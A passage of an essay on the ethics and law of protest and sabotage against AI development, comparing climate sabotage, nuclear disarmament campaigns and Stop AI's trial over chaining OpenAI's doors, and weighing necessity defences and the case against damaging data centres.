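| Just cause | The damage defends something like the right to life | Burning oil endangers people, but it is hard to link one pipeline to particular deaths |
| Reasonable chance of success | It does some real good, perhaps as part of a larger strategy | It delayed the oil by about two months |
| Proportionality | The harm is not too great for the good it does | About $6 million of damage, under 0.2% of the pipeline's budget |
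| Necessity | Nothing less harmful would work | The women had already tried hearings, petitions, boycotts and hunger strikes |
| Discrimination | It targets things, never people | Nobody was hurt, though fires can endanger emergency workers |

Courts sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and Montoya to six. Manson thinks a case can be made for the two women, but not a straightforward one. *Not just war* (2026) is more sceptical about borrowing from the ethics of war, and argues that the dominant modern theory of just war can't justify violent climate protest.

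Manson also answers the objection that saboteurs force their personal morality on a democracy. He thinks they must appeal to a value that nobody may reject, such as basic human rights. Someone sabotaging AI development could appeal to the right to life, but her neighbours can accept that right and still think that the data centre she wants to damage threatens nobody.

### Is damage to property violence?

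A reader of *What to do about climate change (3)* (2022), a Crooked Timber blog post about Malm, asked why anyone should "cede the word violence" when a saboteur has damaged only a pipeline. Malm himself calls property destruction violence, but insists it is very different from violence against a person. Delmas puts property destruction in a separate category because it shares some features with violence and some with non-violence. Plowshares activists, who damaged nuclear weapons, considered their acts non-violent.

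Calling a protest violent makes people more willing to excuse harsh policing, but it doesn't establish whether any property damage was justified. Breaking an office window costs its owner money, whereas damaging a patient's ventilator could kill the patient. Burning down a family's empty house might injure nobody and still be a terrible thing to do to them. It is more useful to ask who depends on the object, whether it is replaceable, and what people nearby will reasonably fear.

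Scheuerman, whom Delmas discusses, finds symbolic damage easier to justify than damage meant to disrupt an activity. A protester who writes a slogan in washable paint on a company's window does little harm and openly makes a point. Someone who disables the company's computers has to show that stopping the computers is worth the harm to everyone who uses them.

### The main objections

The most serious objection is that saboteurs can't be sure that no one will be hurt. Another reader of Crooked Timber said he couldn't think of a way to destroy a pipeline without any risk of injury. A building that looks empty may have a cleaner or a guard inside, and firefighters may have to enter it. Saboteurs who have already left can't help anyone who is hurt, whereas protesters at a sit-in can clear the door if someone collapses.

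Sabotage also frightens people. An employee who hears strangers breaking equipment at night doesn't know that they have promised not to hurt anyone. Roytburg reported that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters. Staff there could reasonably take any damage to the building as a threat.

Secrecy creates a different problem, because the public can't question an unidentified saboteur. A blockader who waits for the police will have to explain herself in court, whereas an anonymous saboteur can only publish a statement. Nobody can ask her what evidence she relied on or whether she knew who was in the building. Delmas replies that some justified lawbreaking has to be secret, such as hiding runaway slaves. But those rescuers needed secrecy to protect the people they hid, while a saboteur often needs it mainly to protect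 herself. Saboteurs can also come forward afterwards, as Reznicek and Montoya did.

A campaign of sabotage may also escalate. If modest damage changes nothing, the argument that justified it seems to justify more, and people who never accepted its limits may join in. According to Roytburg, many commenters on Instagram and TikTok cheered the attack on Altman's home, and one urged the attacker to "do it again". Manson argues that the case for sabotage does not extend to attacking people, because saboteurs can almost always target an object instead, and killing would be disproportionate anyway. He admits that if no argument could rule out attacks on people, all such sabotage would be impermissible, because the theory would legitimise murder.

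Finally, sabotage can lose support, as damage to infrastructure did in the French experiment on climate protests. Sherrell thinks it would weaken the climate movement. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones between 1900 and 2006. But they studied attempts to topple governments, expel occupiers or win independence, so their results are weak evidence about a campaign to regulate companies. Research that Manson cites, which may be more relevant, suggests that the public takes a worse view of environmental sabotage when green parties are gaining ground in elections. If the same is true of AI, December 2026 is a bad time for sabotage, because supporters of regulation have just won control of Congress.

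Such objections may not rule out every case. In *The Morality of Ecosabotage*, Young (2001) examined three arguments against destroying property to protect the environment. They appeal to the social fabric, moral consistency and what would happen if the practice became widespread. He concluded that none of them shows in advance that the consequences of a particular act can't justify it. A saboteur still has to show that her act would have good consequences, which is much harder than answering these arguments.

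### The raid on Elbit Systems

In August 2024, six activists from Palestine Action raided a factory near Bristol owned by Elbit Systems, Israel's largest weapons manufacturer. They wanted to disrupt the production of weapons that they feared would kill people in Gaza, according to *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory* (Melley, 2026). They did £1.2 million of damage and, according to their supporters, destroyed 40 pieces of military equipment, including drones. A clash with guards and police left an officer with a broken back.

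In February 2026 a jury acquitted all six of aggravated burglary but couldn't agree on the charges of criminal damage. After a retrial, a judge sentenced four of them on 12 June. Mondoweiss' *In landmark case, UK judge sentences pro-Palestine activists as terrorists* (2026), from a news site sympathetic to the activists, gives the terms:

- Samuel Corner: eight years and eight months, including a sentence for grievous bodily harm without intent
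- Charlotte Head and Leona Kamio: six years each, less 45 days
- Fatema Zainab Rajwani: five years and eight months, less 45 days

The convictions were for criminal damage and, in Corner's case, the injury, rather than for terrorism offences. But the judge found that the damage had a "terrorist connection", which makes a crime more serious in English law. Melley reported that the judge based this finding on the activists' aim of stopping the company from operating or forcing the government to stop the company's production. British law can treat serious damage to property or serious disruption of an electronic system as terrorism if the aim is to influence the government for a political cause, so an attack on a British data centre could easily qualify.

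Manson objects to calling saboteurs terrorists because it puts people who break machines in the same class as people who bomb crowds. This is a good objection to the word, but it doesn't answer the judge's point that the activists were trying to impose a decision rather than argue for one.

The raid has a stronger claim to success than most sabotage because nobody can use a destroyed drone. The activists also targeted the company that makes the weapons, so most of the financial cost fell on a company they considered culpable. But the injured officer was not making weapons, and people who break into a guarded factory should expect guards and police to try to stop them. Even someone who shares the activists' view of the war should therefore count the danger of such an injury against the raid.

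### Computers and the electricity they use

Sabotage against computers is older than the fear of superintelligence. Between 1980 and 1983, a group in Toulouse calling itself CLODO, a French acronym for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, attacked a local government computer centre and the offices of computer companies, including Philips and Sperry-Univac. Its members said they worked in computing, and they regarded the computer as a tool that powerful people used to keep files on everyone else and to control them. The police never caught them, and the attacks apparently injured nobody.

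CLODO had a reasonable worry about surveillance, but its attacks didn't slow the spread of computers. In 1982, while the group was still active, France launched Minitel, a national network that put computer terminals in millions of homes. The companies CLODO attacked could replace what they had lost, and their customers still wanted computers.

The arson in Berlin did far more harm to bystanders. On 3 January 2026 a fire damaged high-voltage cables in the south-west of the city and cut off power to about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses. It was freezing, and many homes also lost their heating. Hospitals and care homes were in the affected area. Some residents had no electricity until 7 January.

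A letter claimed responsibility in the name of the Volcano Group, a label that far-left arsonists in the region have used for years. Its writers attacked the fossil fuel industry and complained about how much energy AI and data centres consume. They said they had not targeted households and apologised to poorer residents, but expressed little sympathy for villa owners. They didn't justify the arson as a way to prevent human extinction.

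The attack fails every test that Lai and Malm propose. The people who sat in the cold had no control over AI companies, and nobody has shown that the blackout slowed AI development. The apology does little to justify the attack, because anyone who cuts off a district's electricity in winter can foresee that old and sick people will suffer, even if that isn't the aim.

### Would damage to a data centre stop anything?

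An AI saboteur might choose a data centre because it seems more closely connected to the danger than a power cable is. But companies can move computing from one place to another. Suppose a company trains a model in 20 equally large data centres and the work takes 100 days. If it loses one of them for the whole period, the work takes:

100 × 20/19 ≈ 105 days

The saboteur has delayed the training by at most five days. She may not have delayed it at all, because the company could move other work off its remaining machines to keep the training on schedule. Its customers would then bear the loss. A longer delay might let a less careful competitor take the lead.

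Many data centres also serve people who have nothing to do with AI development. In September 2025 an accidental fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline, including postal and emergency services. The risk to these people would be lower at a building used only to train AI, but outsiders often can't tell what is running inside, and hospitals may rely on the same cloud company or power lines.

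Attacks would also give companies and governments a good excuse for secrecy and force. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024. If activists began damaging them, companies could refuse to reveal where they are or what they do, and the police could treat lawful opponents as suspects. The secrecy would be particularly bad for people who want a treaty to halt superintelligence, because inspectors could enforce the treaty only if they knew where the most powerful computers were. Residents who have stopped data centres through local politics need the same information.

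Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of extinction from AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that countries enforcing an international ban should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This controversial proposal doesn't support private sabotage. Governments that had agreed on a ban would have public rules about what counts as a violation and could demand an inspection before attacking, whereas a saboteur would decide alone what counts as a violation and whether one had occurred.

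Anyone defending damage to a data centre would need strong evidence that the work inside was about to cause a catastrophe, and that the damage would prevent the catastrophe rather than move the work elsewhere. They would also have to know who else relied on the data centre, be able to keep those people safe, and explain why no court, regulator or legislature could act in time. Nobody has made such a case for any data centre. Taking evidence that strong to a judge or a newspaper would probably do more to stop the work than damaging the building.

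## What the protests against nuclear weapons show

The closest precedent for the AI protests is the campaign against nuclear weapons. Its members also broke the law because they feared that a technology would destroy civilisation, and experts disagreed about how likely that was. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and we can now compare the campaigners' forecasts and tactics with what happened.

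### Bertrand Russell's case for disobedience

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which held lawful marches to persuade Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. He resigned in October 1960 to head the Committee of 100, a group willing to break the law, according to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*. On 18 February 1961 more than 5,000 people sat down around the Ministry of Defence in London, and the police arrested nobody.

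Russell had defended the tactic the day before in the New Statesman, whose editors printed his article but said they disagreed with his assumptions and his methods. He made a similar case in a speech that April, which he reprinted in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*. His argument had four steps:

1. If the great powers keep their present policies, a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone is very likely.
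2. Voters would reject those policies if they understood the danger, but they are busy, and politicians, official advisers and newspapers mislead them.
3. Lawful campaigning can't correct this, because newspapers ignore it or have grown bored with it.
4. Newspapers do report lawbreaking, and some then let the lawbreakers explain themselves.

Russell's argument is an early version of the view that disobedience can repair a democracy by forcing a neglected question into public debate. He had some evidence that it could force such a question into debate. After the February sit-down, newspapers in Britain and abroad asked for statements of his case that he said they would previously have rejected.

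He was less clear about whether he wanted to persuade or coerce. In the New Statesman he wrote that enough people disobeying together could "compel the so-called statesmen" to give way. In April he told critics that his movement was far too weak to bully anyone and could succeed only by persuasion. He added that if it ever became strong enough to bully, it would no longer need to break the law. That reply works only if the movement became strong by winning over most voters, and a determined minority could paralyse a government long before it had majority support.

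### How likely was nuclear war?

Russell cited several experts. Oskar Morgenstern, an American defence expert, thought thermonuclear war was more likely than not. The scientist and novelist C. P. Snow was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. John Witchell, an engineer who had resigned from Canada's atomic research board in protest at the government's nuclear policy, called nuclear war "a statistical certainty". Russell went further in his April speech to young campaigners in Birmingham. He said that unless the great powers radically changed their policies, it was "in the highest degree improbable" that anyone in the room would be alive in ten years.

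Russell dismissed the official experts who disagreed with him. He thought governments preferred advisers who flattered their prejudices, and that most experts would lose their jobs if they told the truth. His best example was Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's announcement that there would be no war by accident. Russell pointed out that people had already mistaken the moon and flights of geese for Russian missiles, and said he had not come across one independent expert who agreed with Macmillan.

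Ten years later there had been no nuclear war. Russell's forecast was conditional, and governments did change some policies. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct emergency line and agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. A defender of Russell could stress these points, but Russell himself gave up this defence. He accepted that the danger became less immediate after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but later wrote that international policies remained as bad as they had been, "if not worse".

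The long peace is strong evidence against some estimates and hardly any evidence against others. Suppose Russell meant that there was a 95% chance of nuclear war within ten years. If the risk was the same every year, that is about 26% a year, and the chance of getting from 1961 to 2026 without a war would be:

0.05^6.5 ≈ 1 in 290 million

If the risk was 1% a year, the chance would be:

0.99^65 ≈ 52%

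A constant risk of war as high as Russell estimated is almost impossible to believe now, but 65 years of peace are what one might expect if the risk were 1% a year. Even that would have been a terrible gamble, because over 65 years it adds up to a 48% chance of war. The real risk also rose and fell. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and surviving one such crisis proves very little about how high the risk was.

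Whether Russell's estimate was reasonable depends on the evidence he had in 1961, not on how things turned out. He had good evidence of a substantial danger, and later discoveries have strengthened it. During the Cuban crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. But Russell had much weaker evidence that a war would almost certainly kill nearly everyone within ten years. He claimed that almost all independent experts expected disaster fairly soon unless policies changed, but the ones he quoted didn't all say that. Morgenstern said only that war was more likely than not. Snow predicted that some bombs would go off, which could happen without a war that kills nearly everyone. Witchell, as Russell quoted him, gave no date, and even a risk of 1% a year makes war nearly certain eventually. Russell also discounted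 the views of anyone on a government's payroll, so hardly any contrary opinion could count against him.

Stop AI made a similar mistake with its 99% estimate. Russell didn't need such a high figure either, because a substantial risk of nuclear war was enough to justify sitting outside a ministry for an afternoon. AI protesters don't need Russell's theory that official experts hide the danger, because leading figures at AI companies have warned about it themselves.

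### The Committee's rise and fall

In September 1961 a court jailed Russell, then 89, for a week for inciting people to break the law. Newspapers around the world reported it. On 17 September a huge crowd defied a ban on gathering in Trafalgar Square, and police arrested more than 1,300 people.

The Committee took this success as a sign that a mass movement had arrived. In December it tried to send demonstrators to several air bases at once, but the bus company cancelled at the last minute and far fewer people came than the Committee had promised. Prosecutors then charged six organisers under the Official Secrets Act. The judge would not let the defence's experts testify about the danger of nuclear weapons. Five men went to prison for 18 months and a woman for a year. By September 1962 the Committee couldn't find 7,000 people for another sit-down in London, and Russell resigned from its main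 committee the following January. He blamed bad planning and long arguments about whether to campaign against every other social injustice.

### The Livermore blockades

Opponents of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, began with lawful methods. Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs* describes a rally of 4,000 people in 1979 and a lawsuit that won campaigners the use of the laboratory's auditorium, where they held a discussion of the arms race.

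On 21 June 1982 protesters blocked every entrance to a nuclear weapons laboratory. *Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) describes how they sat down in waves, with a new line forming down the road whenever police cleared one. By early afternoon police had arrested 1,332 of about 4,000 people. The authorities reduced the charges to jaywalking, which spared the county the cost of jury trials. Everyone was free within three days. A laboratory official estimated that security cost $500,000 to $1 million, roughly what the laboratory spent on developing nuclear weapons each working day. The public paid for the security, and the laboratory continued its weapons work.

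A second mass blockade in June 1983 led to about 1,100 arrests. The authorities wanted to put the protesters on probation for two years, which would have made protesting again risky. Most refused and stayed in tents on the grounds of the county jail for two weeks, until the authorities gave way, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012). But the crowd was smaller than in 1982. According to the Online Archive of California's *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records*, the organisers held no blockade in 1984 because they feared it would be weaker still, and their group dissolved in 1985.

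Historians credit the blockaders more with influencing how later activists organised, in small groups that decided by consensus, than with changing nuclear policy. Lawful campaigners achieved a clearer result. In the same year as the first mass blockade, Californians voted for a measure calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals.

### What the protests did to the scientists

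In 1961 Russell and three others called on scientists to refuse to work on nuclear weapons, in a declaration recorded in Hansard (1961), the official report of the British Parliament. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wanted to understand the people who did not refuse. He had been an anti-nuclear activist until a scientist from the Livermore weapons laboratory impressed him in a debate at a high school. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to study the laboratory's staff, and he published his findings in *Nuclear Rites*.

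Gusterson told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that many of the scientists were liberals and some had protested against the Vietnam War. He had expected to find conservatives who feared communism. About three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. Most were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons they designed. One said that he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral, but that he felt more comfortable with nuclear weapons because he was convinced nobody would use them. A protester who accused him of planning mass murder would not have addressed that belief.

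The protests did affect people inside the Livermore weapons laboratory. The publisher's summary of *Nuclear Rites* (University of California Press) describes a laboratory thrown into crisis by the crowds at its gates and the end of the Cold War. *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (MIT News) reports that criticism from churches was especially painful for Christian staff. These staff had some support nearby, because the churches in Livermore took a very different position from their national organisations, according to Yee's (1998) review of *Nuclear Rites*.

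But distress didn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Brown (1989), a weapons scientist at Livermore, wrote in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* that passing the demonstrators made him and his colleagues think harder about the ethics of their work, and that this strengthened their convictions. He particularly resented critics who invented theories about the scientists' motives instead of answering their arguments. Brown was defending his own career, and scientists who had lost their convictions might have left or kept quiet. Still, his account is a reason not to assume that making researchers uncomfortable will make them stop.

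Brown was much more positive about a series of private meetings between weapons scientists, academics and religious leaders. Catholic scientists at the laboratory had proposed the meetings to the local bishop after the American bishops published a letter on nuclear weapons. The organisers kept reporters out so that nobody would play to an audience. At first people didn't engage with each other's points, but by the seventh meeting, in December 1988, Brown thought they had begun to listen.

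Gusterson changed his mind about the scientists too. MIT News reported that he had come to see their work as important and honourable. But in his later conversation with Caldicott, he criticised weapons scientists for assuming that international politics would never change, and pointed out that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then given them up.

AI researchers may be easier for protesters to persuade than Livermore's scientists were. A weapons designer who was sure that nobody would use his bombs could dismiss the protesters' main fear, whereas some AI researchers already believe that their field could kill everyone. Protesters can appeal to that belief, but these researchers have probably thought about the risk for longer than the protesters have.

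### Greenham Common

In September 1981 a few dozen people, mostly women, walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The United States planned to keep 96 nuclear cruise missiles there, as part of the deployment that Dworkin discussed in his essay on civil disobedience. The marchers asked for a televised debate with the government. When they didn't get one, they set up a camp, which soon became women-only.

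In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence. On New Year's Day, 44 women climbed into the base and danced on a half-built missile shelter. A court sent 36 of them to prison for two weeks after they refused to promise to keep the peace. Over the following years women blocked the gates, cut the fence and followed missile convoys into the countryside. Most of those convicted received fines or short prison terms. Some turned out to have been right about the law when, in 1990, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the government's bylaws against entering the base were invalid. The bylaws ignored local people's ancient rights to use the common.

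The first missiles arrived at Greenham in November 1983 despite the protests, a few months after the Labour Party, which had promised to keep them out, lost an election badly. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished this whole class of missile, and the last ones left Greenham in 1991.

Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the movement against nuclear weapons, thinks that worldwide public pressure pushed governments towards disarmament. Defenders of the missiles reply that NATO deployed them despite the protests, and that Soviet leaders agreed to the treaty because this gave them something to bargain over. Even if Wittner is right, the Greenham women were part of a movement that mostly marched, lobbied and voted. According to History News Network, two of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's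 advisers credited a lawful appeal, the manifesto against nuclear war that Russell and Albert Einstein signed in 1955.

### The Plowshares Eight

On 9 September 1980 eight Christian activists, including the priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. Two of them distracted a guard. The others hammered on two nose cones made for nuclear warheads, poured their own blood on documents, and prayed until the police came. They became known as the Plowshares Eight, after the biblical prophecy that people will beat their swords into ploughshares.

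A jury convicted all eight of burglary, conspiracy and criminal mischief, and the judge gave some of them five to ten years. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later ruled that they could not argue that the danger of nuclear war justified the damage. In 1990, after nearly a decade of appeals, a court reduced their sentences to the time they had already served.

The damage was largely symbolic, and General Electric could easily make two more nose cones. Historians mainly credit the eight with founding a movement, because other activists have since carried out around 100 similar actions. The company left the nuclear weapons business in 1993 by selling its aerospace division, after a seven-year consumer boycott. The boycott's organisers claimed the sale as a victory, though the company also had commercial reasons to sell. For people who want to influence a private AI company, a boycott may be a better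 model than damaging property.

### How far is AI like the bomb?

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI differ in ways that sometimes help the AI protesters and sometimes hurt them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on the AI protesters' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Mostly governments, carrying out official defence policy | Private companies that no voter chose | Stronger, since they defy a weaker democratic mandate |
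| Object | Thousands of weapons that already existed | Superintelligence, which does not exist yet | Mixed: harder to prove the danger, but nobody has to give up a weapon |
| How it would kill | Known from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and hundreds of tests | Disputed | Weaker |
| Benefits | Deterrence, but no civilian use for a warhead | Possibly enormous, for example in medicine | Weaker, because a ban could cost lives |
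| Checking a treaty | Inspectors can count missiles, and instruments detect explosions | Inspectors could monitor chips and data centres, but software is easy to copy | Weaker |

The most important difference for the epistemic burden is how the technology would kill people. In 1961 experts argued about whether leaders would start a nuclear war, but nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities. AI experts disagree about whether anyone will build superintelligence soon and whether it would kill people. An AI protester therefore has to explain how the technology could kill people, which Russell could take for granted.

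The argument for deterrence was also a stronger reply to protesters than the AI companies' argument about competition. Supporters of nuclear weapons believed that possessing them prevented war, so a successful protest might have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. Brown thought that every year without a major war was further evidence that deterrence worked. That evidence was weaker than he supposed, because even with a 1% risk of war each year, there would have been a 65% chance of avoiding war for the 43 years he had in mind. But his theory was coherent, since a country can keep a missile for decades without firing it. A company can't deter its rivals from losing control of superintelligence by building its own, so it can only hope to be more careful than they are.

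The two arguments do have in common a concern about stopping alone. Russell wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever others did, because he thought they added little to the West's strength. He opposed the same policy for the United States or the Soviet Union because he thought whichever kept its weapons would rule the world. He wanted those two to disarm by agreement, which resembles the conditional halt that Trazzi asked Google DeepMind to promise.

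Any such agreement would need inspectors. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, so scientists could estimate its size from another country. Brown reported that Livermore's own experts used this method and concluded that the Soviet Union was largely respecting a limit on tests, even though the Reagan administration said it was probably cheating. Training an AI model produces no such signal. Inspectors could look for the large numbers of specialised chips and the heavy electricity use that training currently requires, but they might miss a group that had learned to do it with far fewer chips.

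### What AI protesters can learn

Mass lawbreaking lost momentum quickly. The Committee of 100 cancelled a sit-down within a year of its greatest success, and the Livermore organisers gave up mass blockades after two summers. Both could draw on thousands of people, whereas AI blockades have involved dozens. A group that gets public attention with one sit-in would probably do better to spend the next few months recruiting supporters for lawful campaigning than planning a bigger sit-in.

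AI protesters shouldn't cite the nuclear treaties as proof that blockades work. Those treaties came after decades of lawful campaigning, several frightening crises and a change of Soviet leadership, and nobody can tell how much the lawbreaking contributed to them.

Critics of the AI protesters shouldn't take too much comfort from the nuclear record either. Russell was wrong to be so sure that the world would end, but the officials who promised that there could be no accidental war were overconfident too. The world came closer to disaster in 1962 than most people knew at the time.

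## A worked case: the chained doors at OpenAI

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, was apparently the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI development. She was also the first member of the group to stand trial in the city, so a jury has already judged her act under criminal law.

### From the chain to the jail

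Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She had protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons.

A KQED reporter watched the blockade, which took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors and "try to prevent them from building that AGI system". Guido Reichstadter put a steel chain through the door handles and locked it, and several protesters, including Kaufmyn, sat down in front.

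OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

Before the trial, the defence served Sam Altman with a subpoena, hoping he would testify about the dangers of AI. A court quashed it in December 2025. Kaufmyn's expert witness at the trial was Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the technology. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours:

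- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse

Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count because of concerns about free speech, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. On the remaining counts, he sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She began her sentence on 14 August.

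### The necessity defence in California

Kaufmyn admitted what she had done. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defense under which California chooses not to punish someone even though prosecutors have proved the crime. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard jury instruction, lists six elements, and a defendant must show that each is more likely than not to be true.

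| What the defendant must prove | Closest moral test | Kaufmyn's position |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | The kind of wrong, and its urgency | Extinction is bad enough, but an emergency is hard to show |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Last resort | Weak, since she could lobby, sue or protest on the pavement |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Proportionality | Strong, if people could still get out of the building |
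| She actually believed the act was necessary | Sincerity | Fairly strong, since she risked jail |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | The epistemic burden | Arguable about the danger, weak about the need for a chain |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | None of the earlier tests | Strong, though an OpenAI engineer might struggle |

Kaufmyn doesn't obviously have to prove that extinction is more likely than not. Most people would call a gas leak an emergency if it had a one-in-ten chance of blowing up a house. Her difficulty is that the legal defence requires the act to be necessary to prevent the harm, and chaining the doors on a Saturday, when the office was closed, prevented nothing. A moral case for a sit-in can instead rest on the modest good it might do as part of a larger campaign.

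The law can also penalise what moral theories of civil disobedience recommend. Rawls wanted protesters to give fair notice, and King's volunteers trained before they marched. But in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), careful preparation counted against Wayne Hsiung, who had helped organise the removal of birds from one poultry farm and supported a similar raid on another. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* quotes the judges' reasoning: the activists had taken legal advice, hired a vet and trained in groups, which undermined any claim that they were responding to an emergency. There was also no evidence that Hsiung had used a legal procedure for private complaints about cruelty. Stop AI's blockades were planned too, so this reasoning would be a serious obstacle for Kaufmyn.

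### Did her jury consider necessity?

Published accounts don't settle whether Begert told the jurors that they could acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. On the eve of the trial, Gazetteer SF reported that the question was still open. Afterwards, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Both that account and Russell's appearance as a witness suggest that the jurors heard the argument.

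But Begert could have admitted Russell's testimony for a different reason. The judges in Hsiung's case rejected necessity as a defence, yet still overturned two of his three convictions. They held that an honest but mistaken belief in a legal right of necessity can show that a defendant lacked the particular intent some crimes require. Kaufmyn was also convicted of one of those crimes, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. The ruling came weeks before her verdict. Reichstadter had claimed a "right of necessity" just before he locked the chain, so the defence had some evidence that the group honestly believed it had such a right.

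Her conviction might therefore mean that 12 jurors weighed the danger from AI and rejected her defence, or only that they applied the law of trespass. Anyone citing the verdict as the public's judgement on AI risk should first read the judge's instructions in court file 25404422.

### Nuclear and climate cases

American judges often don't let juries consider a necessity defence. According to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, guidance for federal courts in the western states, a defendant may present the defence to the jury only if her evidence, read as favourably to her as possible, establishes every element.

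The best-known ruling on protesters is *United States v. Schoon*, which the same court decided in 1991. About 30 people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood around and disrupted its work because they opposed American aid to El Salvador. The court ruled that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience. It gave three reasons:

1. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as the kind of harm that the defence exists to prevent.
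2. Breaking an unrelated law is unlikely to stop the harm, because someone else has to change the policy.
3. Protesters always have a legal alternative, since they can petition Congress.

Kaufmyn's disobedience was indirect, because she had no objection to trespass law. *Schoon* doesn't bind California's state courts, but a judge there could find it persuasive. Its first reason fits her case badly, since Congress never adopted a policy of building superintelligence. The second and third fit better, but the third treats petitioning Congress as an adequate alternative no matter how slowly Congress moves, which would be absurd if a catastrophe were a week away.

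Opponents of nuclear weapons have mostly lost when they argued necessity, as the Plowshares Eight did in Pennsylvania. But in 1985 an Illinois jury heard the defence from people who had protested at a naval training centre against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America, and acquitted them.

Climate protesters have had more success. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016, and a jury convicted him of burglary. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2019 because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. In England, a jury in 2008 acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted a power station's chimney. They used a related defence, that they were protecting other property from climate change. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for them, much as Russell did for Kaufmyn.

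### Should juries hear the defence?

Civil disobedience is an appeal to fellow citizens, and 12 of them are on the jury. If a judge excludes the defendant's reasons, jurors see someone who sat in front of a door and apparently wouldn't move. Stop AI wanted its trial to be the first in which ordinary people were asked about the risk of extinction from AI. Jurors are also used to deciding whether a fear was reasonable, as in self-defence cases, and they can reject the defence if it is weak.

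California's attorney general objects that the *Hsiung* ruling makes a defendant's own moral code a defence to some crimes. "In short, a belief in necessity is now a defense," his office wrote, according to *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026). By July 2026, both sides had asked the state's Supreme Court to review the case. The objection matters because jurors may acquit people whose causes they like. California already denies the defence to people who interfere with someone else's constitutional right, a rule its courts applied to protesters at an abortion clinic when abortion was a constitutional right.

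Keeping the defence from jurors doesn't remove this problem. In July 2022, six British health workers cracked windows at JP Morgan's London headquarters because the bank financed fossil fuels. Their legal defences were no longer available at trial, yet the first jury couldn't agree and a second acquitted all six in February 2026, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn*. American jurors can also acquit against the law, and prosecutors can't appeal. A juror tempted to do this for Kaufmyn should ask whether she would want other jurors to do the same for people who chained the door of an abortion clinic.

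The best compromise is for judges to let defendants explain their reasons, with some expert evidence, but to instruct jurors on necessity only when there is real evidence for every element of the defense. Under that rule, Begert should have let Kaufmyn describe the danger, but could reasonably have refused the instruction because Kaufmyn had so many legal alternatives.

An acquittal wouldn't have given Stop AI the freedom it hoped for to keep blocking OpenAI's doors. One jury's verdict doesn't bind the next, so prosecutors could have charged the group again after its next blockade.

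### Must she accept punishment?

Like Rawls, King expected protesters to accept punishment. He thought that someone who openly breaks an unjust law and willingly goes to jail shows great respect for law. The historian Howard Zinn disagreed, asking why someone whose disobedience was right should agree that the state may punish her for it.

Zinn is right that a protester needn't think she deserves her punishment. But she owes the people she burdened an explanation, and she can't give one if she runs away. She should therefore turn up in court, tell the truth and obey the sentence while she challenges it by lawful means. She can still plead necessity.

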